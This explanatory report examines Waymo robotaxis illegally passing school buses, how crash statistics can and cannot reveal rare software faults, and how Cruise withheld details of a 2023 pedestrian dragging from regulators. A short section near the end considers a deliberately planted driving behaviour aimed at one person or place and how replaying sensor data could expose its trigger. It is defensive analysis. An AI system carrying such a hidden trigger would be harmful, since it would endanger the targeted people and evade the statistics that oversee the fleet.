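School bus cameras in Austin, Texas, had also recorded Waymo cars passing illegally, but at first nobody looked for them in the footage. The school district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, an assistant chief of the district's police said that no bus driver had reported a Waymo car and that the Atlanta case had prompted the district to review its footage. By 20 November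 the district had found 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. By late January 2026, Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations going back to May 2025, Blad reports.

Waymo's crash reports could not have revealed these violations, because the Standing General Order covers only crashes and these cars hit nothing. Bus cameras record the offence whether or not anyone gets hurt. In Austin, they automatically send suspected violations to a contractor, BusPatrol, for review (FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). The citation then goes by post to the car's registered owner, which is Waymo for all of its robotaxis, so the offences are easy to group by fleet once somebody thinks of doing so. This method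 works only where buses carry cameras. The Los Angeles school district told Blad it had no documented incidents, but that is reassuring only if its buses would have recorded them.

Waymo knew more about the problem than the schools did. Its own monitoring detected a school-bus incident on 22 September, and in October its engineers were already analysing a rise in such events.

### Why the cars drove on

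Waymo explained the failure in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which the company declared the defect. The cars have features meant to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that change, the software could treat a car that had stopped or was slowing for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on to get out of the way.

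The rule to move aside is sensible when a city bus is trying to pull out. The problem came from combining that rule with the new predictions, so testing either alone could have missed it.

On 30 October a Waymo safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. The cars received it in stages between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first event that Waymo traced to the fault. On 10 December Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. Waymo owned all of them and had already updated them, so the recall did not change how they drove.

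The fault does not seem to explain every violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all dated between 25 September and 14 November. But Austin's 19 videos begin on 19 August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and Atlanta's count begins in May, before the faulty release existed.

### Driving on through the repair

Waymo told the Austin district on 5 November that software updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied in a letter dated 20 November, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), that five violations had happened since then. Waymo's assurance was premature, because the last cars did not receive the update until 17 November. But the five violations are weak evidence against the fix. The latest of the 19 videos dates from 14 November, so the cars involved may still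 have had the old software.

In the letter, the district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee they would obey the law. Waymo refused, saying it disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. On 24 November Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped or would stop operating at those times, and whether it planned a recall. Waymo decided on the recall eight days later.

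In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to suspend service when it has proof that its cars are breaking traffic law. He points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

Waymo argued in its defence that its updated cars performed better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). If so, a suspension could have made things worse by moving passengers into human-driven cars. Drivers of all kinds had received more than 6,700 school-bus citations in Austin since August, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Waymo's 19 violations equal about 0.3% of that total. Waymo's record would be better than human drivers' only if its cars made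 up more than 0.3% of the traffic that met stopped buses. Nobody has published that share, so the public figures can't confirm or refute Waymo's claim.

The violations after 17 November are harder to excuse. On 1 December a Waymo passed a bus that had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute while students boarded (Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*). In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot, and the company tested two cars there for four hours. Two or three more violations followed, including one on 19 December in which a car moved through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations.

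### A wrong answer from Michigan

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot enforce rules, opened its own investigation in January 2026. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), covers an incident in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January.

1. An empty Waymo, approaching from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students.
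2. The car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
4. The car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

Five human drivers passed the same bus during that stop, four of them before the Waymo did.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, although the trade magazine School Bus Fleet headlined its report *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The agent's answer was wrong, but the preliminary account does not explain why or describe what the agent could see. Waymo's design also matters, because one mistaken word was enough to set the car moving. The company could require a second agent to confirm a "No", or have the car wait whenever its cameras still show something like a stop arm.

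The November correction would not have prevented this incident. It dealt with cars that wrongly classified themselves as being in the way, whereas this car stopped, could not identify the scene with confidence, and followed bad advice. Cars can therefore keep passing buses for another reason even after a fix removes the fault it targeted.

It is still unknown how often remote assistance contributed to the other incidents. The NTSB is also examining an incident on 14 January, which involved a bus on a special-needs route, and another on 25 March (Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*).

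### The recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system. It could lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reviews the filing. NHTSA refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and says that most of the incidents in its earlier evaluation happened after 17 November 2025. It marks the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential. The filing lists eight citations from the Austin district, fewer than the 19 violations in the district's letter, and Bot Mutiny could not explain the difference.

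Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March". This reply deserves some weight. Austin recorded at least six violations between 17 November and 25 March, or about 0.4 per school week, excluding holidays. Roughly 20 school weeks then passed before the query opened. If the rate had not changed, Austin's cameras should have caught about eight more violations in that time, and catching none by chance would be very unlikely.

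If the statement is complete, something probably improved in the spring. The cause could be later software, better instructions for remote staff or fewer trips near buses at school hours, but none of these would show that the November fix worked. Cars could also have passed buses without being cited, because a citation requires a camera, a reviewer and a police force that issues tickets.

Fines have been Waymo's main penalty for the violations. Austin's tickets are $300 each, so tickets for all 24 violations counted by mid-January would have totaled $7,200.

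### Did the fix work?

According to NHTSA, most incidents came after the fix, but this is weak evidence that the fix failed unless we also know how many times cars met a stopped school bus before and after it. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months when the update was complete, and nearly a year passed between then and the query, so there could have been more incidents after the fix even if the rate was much lower.

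Suppose a fleet had 20 incidents in the 10 school weeks before a fix and 30 in the 30 school weeks after it, so that 60% came afterwards. Before the fix, its cars met 2,000 stopped buses a week, or 20,000 in all. That gives a rate of 1 incident per 1,000 encounters. The rate after the fix depends on a number that the incident reports do not contain:

| Encounters a week after the fix | Total in 30 weeks | Incidents per 1,000 encounters | Change in the rate |
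|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 15,000 | 2.0 | Doubled |
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 1.0 | None |
| 2,000 | 60,000 | 0.5 | Down 50% |
| 2,500 | 75,000 | 0.4 | Down 60% |

The top row could describe a company that kept most of its cars away from schools when buses were running. Its weekly incidents would fall even though its software had become worse at handling school buses.

Incidents fell from two a week to one. If the number of weekly encounters stayed the same, an outsider would not need to know it, because the rate halved whether the cars met 2,000 buses a week or 9,000. This shortcut fails once the fleet changes size. Waymo's recalls covered 3,067 vehicles in December 2025, 3,791 in May 2026 (Fox Business, *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*) and 4,488 in November 2026 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Those figures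 imply that the fleet averaged about a quarter more vehicles over the year, which might suggest using the bottom row.

This recall query covers only fifth-generation vehicles, whose number fell slightly, from 3,067 to 2,895. Dividing their incidents by the whole fleet's encounters with school buses would make the fix look better than it was. The number of vehicles is also a poor substitute for the number of encounters, since a car that operates at night or moves to a city with few school buses may hardly ever encounter one.

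Chance adds more uncertainty. With 20 incidents before and 30 after, and the same number of encounters each week, the best estimate is a 50% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 72%. The fix almost certainly helped, but perhaps only a little.

A recall is supposed to remove the defect, so even a real reduction in incidents may not be enough. Investigators also have to sort the 30 later incidents by cause. If all 30 came from wrong answers by remote staff, the software fix worked and Waymo has a second problem to solve, but if 25 came from the original fault, the fix failed. Waymo could test the fix directly by running the corrected software on recordings of the earlier incidents and checking whether the car stays stopped.

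A short trial like the one in the Austin parking lot cannot replace this analysis. At one approach a minute, four hours allow 240 approaches, so testers would probably miss a fault that appears once in 1,000 encounters. They can improve the odds by recreating situations in which cars failed before, but then they will mostly find faults they already know about.

### What a regulator should demand

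The only public figure for how often Waymo's cars encounter school buses comes from its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, who wrote in January 2026 of "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". That could mean 2,000 or 9,000, and Peña did not say whether the figure included moving buses.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December 2025, required Waymo to state how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. For each incident, Waymo also had to give the software version, explain how it learned of the incident, and supply video, even if the incident did not count as a reportable crash. If remote assistance was involved, Waymo had to supply video of that too.

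This list is good but has one important gap, because a single total for each vehicle cannot be divided into encounters before and after the fix. To judge the remedy, NHTSA needs the encounters broken down by week, city and software version, with the same definition of an encounter throughout. The software version matters more than the date because vehicles were running both old and new versions between 5 and 17 November. NHTSA could compare the versions over those 12 days in the same weather and school term, though there may be too few incidents for a conclusive result.

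NHTSA should also check the company's list of incidents against the school districts' footage. Suppose bus cameras in one city recorded 20 violations and the company's own monitoring had caught 15 of them. That would suggest the monitoring catches about three-quarters of incidents, so a company that reported 60 nationwide would probably have had about 80. The estimate assumes the monitoring works equally well in other cities, so several districts should take part.

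Finally, NHTSA could publish the total incidents and total encounters for each software version. These counts would reveal little about how Waymo's software works, but they would let a school district work out for itself whether the cars outside its schools had become safer.

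## Waymo's crash statistics: what fleet mileage can and cannot reveal

Waymo publishes how far its cars drive, but not how often they meet stopped school buses. The mileage and the crash reports Waymo must send to NHTSA together form the largest public safety record of any driverless fleet. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. A fault that made the cars crash often would show up in this record, but a rare one could go undetected for years.

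### The record to June 2026

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and compares its total with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance on surface streets in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Air bag opens in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
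| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but treat the human rate as exact. Chance barely affects the human rate because it is based on billions of miles, but a systematic error in that rate would shift every figure in the table.

The reduction varies widely by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, while human drivers would have had 404. For rear-end crashes, the figures are 88 and 169, a reduction of only 48%.

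An auditor looking for a hidden fault should start with rear-end crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or triggered an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Most of these look like mistakes by the other driver, but in a couple of cases the Waymo may have braked for something that was not there. If a software fault caused such braking, most of the resulting crashes would look like the other driver's mistake in the statistics.

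### How Waymo makes the comparison

Waymo's researchers published the method in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, when the record stood at 56.7 million miles. It has four steps:

1. They take the fleet's crashes from its reports under the Standing General Order and divide them by its driverless miles.
2. They calculate a human crash rate from police records and official mileage estimates for the same counties, using only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.
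3. They weight the human rate towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile.
4. For crashes with any injury, they raise the human rate, because an estimated 32% of such crashes never reach the police.

Both rates count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The second figure is the one to compare with a robotaxi's crash rate.

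The comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane. According to Understanding AI, an SUV steering around it collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo reported the crash to NHTSA, but the comparison excludes it. The exclusion is fair in one way, since police records also leave out human-driven cars that nothing touched. But the published rates still miss some of the harm a car can cause by stopping in the wrong place.

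### Analyses from outside the company

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Its researchers read the federal reports of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, which allowed them to exclude the scrapes that only a robotaxi company has to report.

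Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that passed this test in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers had 4.06 per million. The rate was therefore 68% lower, with a confidence interval of 60 to 75%. Some of the more detailed results are much less certain:

- Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often, but this rests on two crashes.
- Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, a difference that chance could just about explain.
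- Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate. Collision Repair Mag gives the distance there as about 555,000 miles, which at the published rate means only two crashes.

Insurance claims avoid the problem of crashes that nobody reports to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study covering 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers, and bodily injury claims were 92% lower. The reinsurer Swiss Re led the study with Waymo, so it is only partly independent.

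*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types in driverless and human driving, which allows it to include operators that publish no mileage. It uses 828 incidents from federal data covering 2021 to 2024 and a national sample of police-reported crashes. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. This method cannot show whether a fleet crashes too often overall, but it could show that one type of crash makes up an unusually large share of a fleet's crashes, even if the owner keeps its mileage secret.

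### Disputes over the human benchmark

Critics say that beating the average driver is too easy. The average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Streetsblog's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) makes this objection in its title, and Teoh and colleagues agree that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a fleet safe. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The insurance study also compared Waymo with the newest human-driven cars, which is a partly stricter test. Waymo's claims were still 86% lower for property damage and 90% lower for injury.

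The correction for unreported human crashes has a modest effect on the comparison. Without it, the human rate for injury crashes drops from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction drops from 82% to 74%. Waymo applies no such correction to crashes with serious injuries or air bag deployments, where the reductions are at least as large.

The choice of roads has a bigger effect. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's figure is about 4.6, still more than three times as high. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive. Waymo's choice is reasonable, but using the lower human figure would shrink the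 reduction implied by its current San Francisco rate of 0.67 from 90% to 47%. That comparison disadvantages Waymo, because its rate includes minor injuries that a human driver might never report.

Neither comparison adjusts for time of day. This could bias the results against Waymo, since crash rates are higher late at night and 41% of its crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers.

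Another dispute concerns empty cars. Nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang estimates that empty vehicles explain about 42% of the apparent difference in how often driverless and human crashes injure someone. Waymo points out that air bags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and that air-bag crashes show a similar reduction to injury crashes. This supports the overall result, but injury figures for empty and occupied cars are still not comparable.

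Finally, the mileage figures come from Waymo, and Teoh and colleagues had to use them too. Waymo's injury rate would match the human rate only if its cars had driven about 48 million miles instead of the 271 million it reported, and an exaggeration that large would be hard to hide. A small exaggeration could go unnoticed but would hardly change the conclusion.

The written accounts of crashes are weaker evidence. Operators write them, and Jang found that they often omit facts recorded elsewhere in the same reports. Of 512 reports that named a police agency, Jang's language model classified 240 as too minor for a police report, and in 237 of those the account never mentioned the police. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other party, but the model identified this from the account in only seven. Teoh and colleagues relied on such accounts,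 so they may have missed some crashes, although they counted doubtful cases against Waymo.

### Deaths and the 275-million-mile threshold

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. They started with the most favourable case, a fleet that never has a fatal crash.

If deaths occur at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which is almost exactly e^(−*rn*). If that chance is below 5%, a record of *n* miles without a death rules out the rate *r* with 95% confidence. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the chance falls to 5% when *rn* = 3, so the highest rate still compatible with the record is about 3/*n*.

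The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013, and dividing 3 by that rate gives a threshold of 275 million miles. Since 2014 the rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), so the threshold today is between about 215 and 275 million miles.

Waymo ended June 2026 just below the upper figure of 275 million miles. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles at the end of March, so the fleet was adding nearly 4 million a week and must have passed the upper figure in July. Baidu's Apollo Go had covered more than 118 million driverless miles by February, according to Understanding AI. Second-quarter results cited by FintecDaily put the total at more than 240 million kilometres, or about 149 million miles. But the Chinese government does not release crash data, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone died in crashes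 over those miles.

Waymo's were not. At least three people have died in crashes that involved one of its driverless cars:

- On 19 January 2025 a Tesla travelling at about 98 mph hit several vehicles waiting at a red light in San Francisco, among them an empty Waymo (Hastings and Hastings' *Waymo (AV) accident statistics*).
- In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the rear corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn into a car park. Waymo's account to the regulator, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, adds that the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian. The rider fell into the path of another car.
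- On 7 August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man, who was then thrown against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police (CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026)).

No published account describes the Waymo as at fault in any of these deaths. Applying the 3/*n* rule to zero known deaths caused by Waymo would give a figure that is not comparable with the human rate of 1.09, because the human rate covers every road death, whoever caused it.

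A fairer comparison counts every fatal crash involving either Waymo or human-driven vehicles. In the IIHS data, human-driven vehicles were in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which implies about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If the San Francisco and Tempe crashes were Waymo's only fatal ones through June, a fleet with the human crash rate would do that well by chance about 6% of the time. This is encouraging but just misses the usual 5% standard, and the cities and years do not match exactly. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to report a separate result for deaths. In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, Zipper (2026) answered "We Don't Know", which remains defensible for deaths.

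Measuring the death rate precisely would take far longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with 96 deaths expected over that distance, before its death rate could be estimated to within 20%. At 4 million miles a week, that would take 42 years.

### How an average hides a rare fault

Smart Cities Dive quotes Jonathan Adkins, head of the association of US state highway safety offices, as saying that people should judge this technology by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video". That is good advice for judging a fleet's overall safety but poor advice for finding hidden faults. The school-bus violations, for example, involved no crashes and came to light through a video.

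Even a fault that causes crashes can go unnoticed in a fleet's crash total. For example, if a fleet averages 80 injury crashes a year and a hidden fault adds 5, the total of 85 would look normal, because chance alone makes the yearly total vary by about 9 (the square root of 80). An analyst who raised the alarm only at 96 or more crashes, to keep false alarms below 5%, would catch the fault in about one year out of eight. With data pooled across years, the analyst would still need about 20 years to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

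Now suppose that all 5 extra crashes happen in one condition that makes up 0.1% of the miles, such as driving towards a low sun on wet roads. The expected number of crashes in that condition is normally 0.08 a year. The probability of 5 or more by chance is about 1 in 40 million, so counting crashes by condition would reveal an excess that is undetectable in the total.

The analyst has to know which category to examine, however. There are thousands of candidates, including street layouts, types of weather, kinds of road user and combinations of these. If the analyst tests 2,000 of them, each covering 0.1% of the miles, coincidences start to look like discoveries:

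| Crashes in a condition that expects 0.08 | Chance in one condition | Conditions expected to show this by luck, out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 1 in 330 | 6 |
| 3 or more | 1 in 12,000 | 0.16 |
| 4 or more | 1 in 620,000 | 0.003 |
| 5 or more | 1 in 40 million | 0.00005 |

Two crashes would be strong evidence if the analyst had named the condition beforehand, but they are very weak evidence in a search this wide. The analyst would need four to be confident.

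Analysts can also mislead themselves by defining a category after seeing the crashes. Someone who notices three crashes near hospitals on rainy Sundays can define a category that contains only those three, and the calculation will make them look impossible to explain by chance. The remedy is to treat the pattern as a suspicion and test it on new data, or to recreate the situation in a simulator and see whether the car fails again.

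Outside researchers can check whether a particular district has too many crashes, because Waymo publishes its mileage for small squares on the map. But Teoh and colleagues could not calculate crash rates for wet roads or darkness, because they had no mileage for those conditions. They recommend that companies report mileage by month, by location and by whether anyone was supervising the car.

### Raising the alarm as data arrive

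If crashes happen in spring, waiting for a yearly total delays their detection by months. Testing the data every week at the usual 5% significance level is faster, but each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. Sequential monitoring uses a threshold that accounts for repeated checks, so the data can be checked continuously. The mathematician Abraham Wald developed a version of this method in the 1940s, and it can run on a simple score.

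In the invented fleet, the analyst might ask whether crashes in the wet, low-sun condition are happening at the normal rate or ten times as often. The score starts at zero:

1. Each crash in that condition adds 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10.
2. As the fleet drives, the score falls by 9 for every crash that the normal rate predicts. With 0.08 expected a year, that is 0.72 a year.
3. The alarm goes off when the score passes 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20. This keeps the chance of ever having a false alarm below 5%.

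If the 5 crashes are evenly spread over the year, the second crash raises the score to 4.3 and triggers the alarm after about five months. If the analyst monitors 2,000 conditions at once, the limit has to rise to 10.6, and only the fifth crash, at the end of the year, triggers the alarm.

A long period with few crashes would push the score far below zero, and a new fault would then take longer to detect. Analysts often prevent this by not letting the score fall below zero, though this causes some false alarms over the years. They can also get faster warnings by scoring more common events, such as sudden braking or minor contacts, but only the operator has full records of these.

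### Why each update weakens the evidence

All these calculations assume that what they measure stays the same. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, says Kalra and Paddock's figures assume that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. A driverless fleet breaks both conditions because the company updates the software and expands into new streets and cities.

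Waymo combines all its software releases in one record because splitting the data would make the results less certain. This is sensible for measuring the service's average effect, but in an audit it credits today's software with miles that earlier versions drove. Waymo had recorded 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so more than a third of the total dates from the first half of 2026, and even those six months may cover several releases.

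Suppose a release stays in use for six weeks and drives 24 million miles. If nobody dies, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit on its death rate of 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than ten times the human rate. Injury crashes are slightly more informative. At Waymo's usual rate there would be about 16, and the total would have to reach 24 before chance became an unlikely explanation for the increase. A release that made the cars 20% more dangerous would probably be replaced before anyone could detect the change in its crash record.

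Some of the evidence gathered before a software update still applies after it. If engineers change only how the car chooses a parking place, its record at junctions probably still applies, but much less of that record applies if they replace the network that recognises pedestrians. People outside the company cannot judge how much still applies without knowing what changed. Waymo says it tests every release against its own safety criteria before putting it on the road. The public cannot see these tests but has to rely mainly on them when the software is new.

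### Harm aimed at one person or place

Crash statistics detect patterns that repeat, so they are poor at catching a planted behaviour with a single target. Suppose the invented fleet's 80 yearly crashes are spread over 100,000 street corners with equal traffic. Each corner would have an average of 0.0008 crashes a year, so a crash at any given corner is unlikely, but 80 still happen across the city every year. If one of them was deliberate, the crash counts would not distinguish it from the others.

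A second crash at the same corner would stand out, because coincidence would produce a repeat somewhere among the 100,000 corners only about once in 30 years. The statistics therefore become useful after the second victim, provided that the analyst can tell where each crash happened. NHTSA's public reports have not always made this easy. The published account of the Tempe crash has its street names blacked out, and the reporting form had no postcode field between June and September 2025. Waymo publishes crash locations itself.

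A person is harder to protect than a place, because people move around and nobody counts how often the fleet's cars encounter any one individual. If the attacker wants only one victim, there will be no second crash to find, so investigators would have to examine the first one closely. For example, they could replay the car's sensor recordings through the same software with a different pedestrian in the same position. If the software brakes for the substitute but not for the victim, they have a reason to look for a trigger.

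## Cruise in San Francisco: a company that did not tell regulators what its car had done

On 2 October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries. More than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging by the next morning, but the company left it out of its first accounts to the press, two state agencies and NHTSA. Omissions like this can also distort crash statistics such as Waymo's.

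Most of the details come from two investigations that Cruise (2024) commissioned and published. The engineering firm Exponent analysed what the car did, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company told the authorities. Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors but no regulators. Exponent's published analysis is partly redacted.

### Why the car moved again

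At about 9:29 p.m. a Nissan and the Cruise car set off side by side on a green light. The pedestrian, crossing against the signal, had walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, carried her for 1.7 seconds and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Nissan's driver fled.

Exponent reconstructed what the Cruise car did next:

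1. Once the Nissan had hit her, the software tracked the pedestrian only intermittently. The car began to brake a quarter of a second before contact and struck her at 18.6 mph.
2. To work out which side of the car has been hit, the collision detector uses the last tracked positions of nearby objects. The lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, had a view of only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The detector therefore registered a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her.
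3. For a side impact, the software chose to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software rejected the spot as a stopping place.
5. After a halt of less than a tenth of a second, the car drove on with the pedestrian underneath and reached 7.7 mph. It came to rest 8.8 seconds after hitting her.

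The car stopped when it did only because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Otherwise it could have kept going for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to stop.

The car dragged her because of an error about her position. Its failure to classify her as a pedestrian was not a cause, because after a collision the software treats anything that isn't a vehicle as if it were a person. A test of how well the car recognised pedestrians could therefore have missed the fault.

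Exponent concluded that the first impact may have been unavoidable, and that a human driver would probably have hit her too. But by its own figures, the car could have avoided her completely by braking no later than the moment she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before contact. If it had braked when the Nissan hit her, it would have had about two seconds to spare. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also holds that the car had several ways to avoid the impact, and that Cruise could have prevented the dragging by making its cars wait for confirmation from remote staff before moving after such a crash.

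### What Cruise knew by the next morning

A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood leading to the car, and the pictures were in a company database by 2:23 a.m. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer wrote in a company chat channel with 77 members that the car had apparently moved with the pedestrian underneath. Staff discussed this at a 6 a.m. crisis meeting of more than 100 people, and senior leaders discussed it at 6:45. By then the chat channel also had a 45-second video from nine of the car's cameras that showed the car dragging the pedestrian.

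The leaders were preoccupied with the news coverage, which had left out the Nissan and blamed Cruise for the whole crash. Cruise showed reporters a video that proved the Nissan had hit her first, but the video ended before the dragging. Cruise also told them that its car "came to a complete stop immediately" after the impact. Staff kept repeating this into the afternoon, hours after its leaders had learned that it was untrue.

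Around midday, safety staff and engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". That is a poor reason to keep a fleet on the road, because every car with the same software could respond the same way if the situation recurred. Cruise's driverless cars stayed in service for about three more weeks.

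### What each authority was told

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates passenger service. Cruise contacted both on 3 October, along with NHTSA and the city.

| Audience | What Cruise presented on 3 October | First certain access to the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A summary without the dragging, and a video that froze | 3 October, 1:40 p.m. |
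| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, played several times | 3 October, 3:30 p.m. |
| DMV | A summary without the dragging, and a video whose length is disputed | 13 October |
| CPUC | A phone call that did not mention the dragging | 19 October |

According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise planned to let the video "speak for itself" and then answer questions. Notes from a meeting to prepare for the NHTSA call show that a company lawyer saw the dragging as the "biggest issue". During the call, the video kept cutting out, the presenter paused it to take questions and never restarted it, and nobody mentioned the dragging.

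Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon. Less than an hour later it filed the one-day crash report that the Standing General Order then required. The report was supposed to include "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but Cruise's account ended before the dragging. The paralegal who drafted it had not been told about the dragging, and the lawyers who reviewed the draft did not add it. In a second report, due ten days after the crash, Cruise said there was nothing new. Cruise corrected the record on 3 November, after GM pressed for a fuller account.

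### The dispute over the DMV video

The DMV and Cruise disagree about what happened at their meeting. In its suspension order, which CPUC (2023) attached to a ruling, the DMV states that the video ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not disclose any further movement. All but one of the Cruise participants told Quinn Emanuel that they had shown the full video, although the connection was poor. A forensic check of the presenter's computer could not settle whether they had.

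A later exchange partly supports Cruise. On 13 October the company showed the DMV a longer video from six cameras, without the low front views that captured the impact best. A DMV official objected that this was not the video they had seen before, and asked for the nine-camera version. The objection suggests that the DMV had already seen at least part of the full video, though not necessarily the end. Either way, Cruise's staff knew about the dragging and did not mention it.

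It is harder to say whether anyone meant to deceive the authorities. Two employees recalled hearing second-hand that a colleague was relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging. But Cruise sent the video to NHTSA and played it repeatedly to city officials on the same day, which it would have been unlikely to do if it were trying to hide the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead, and blamed poor leadership and coordination.

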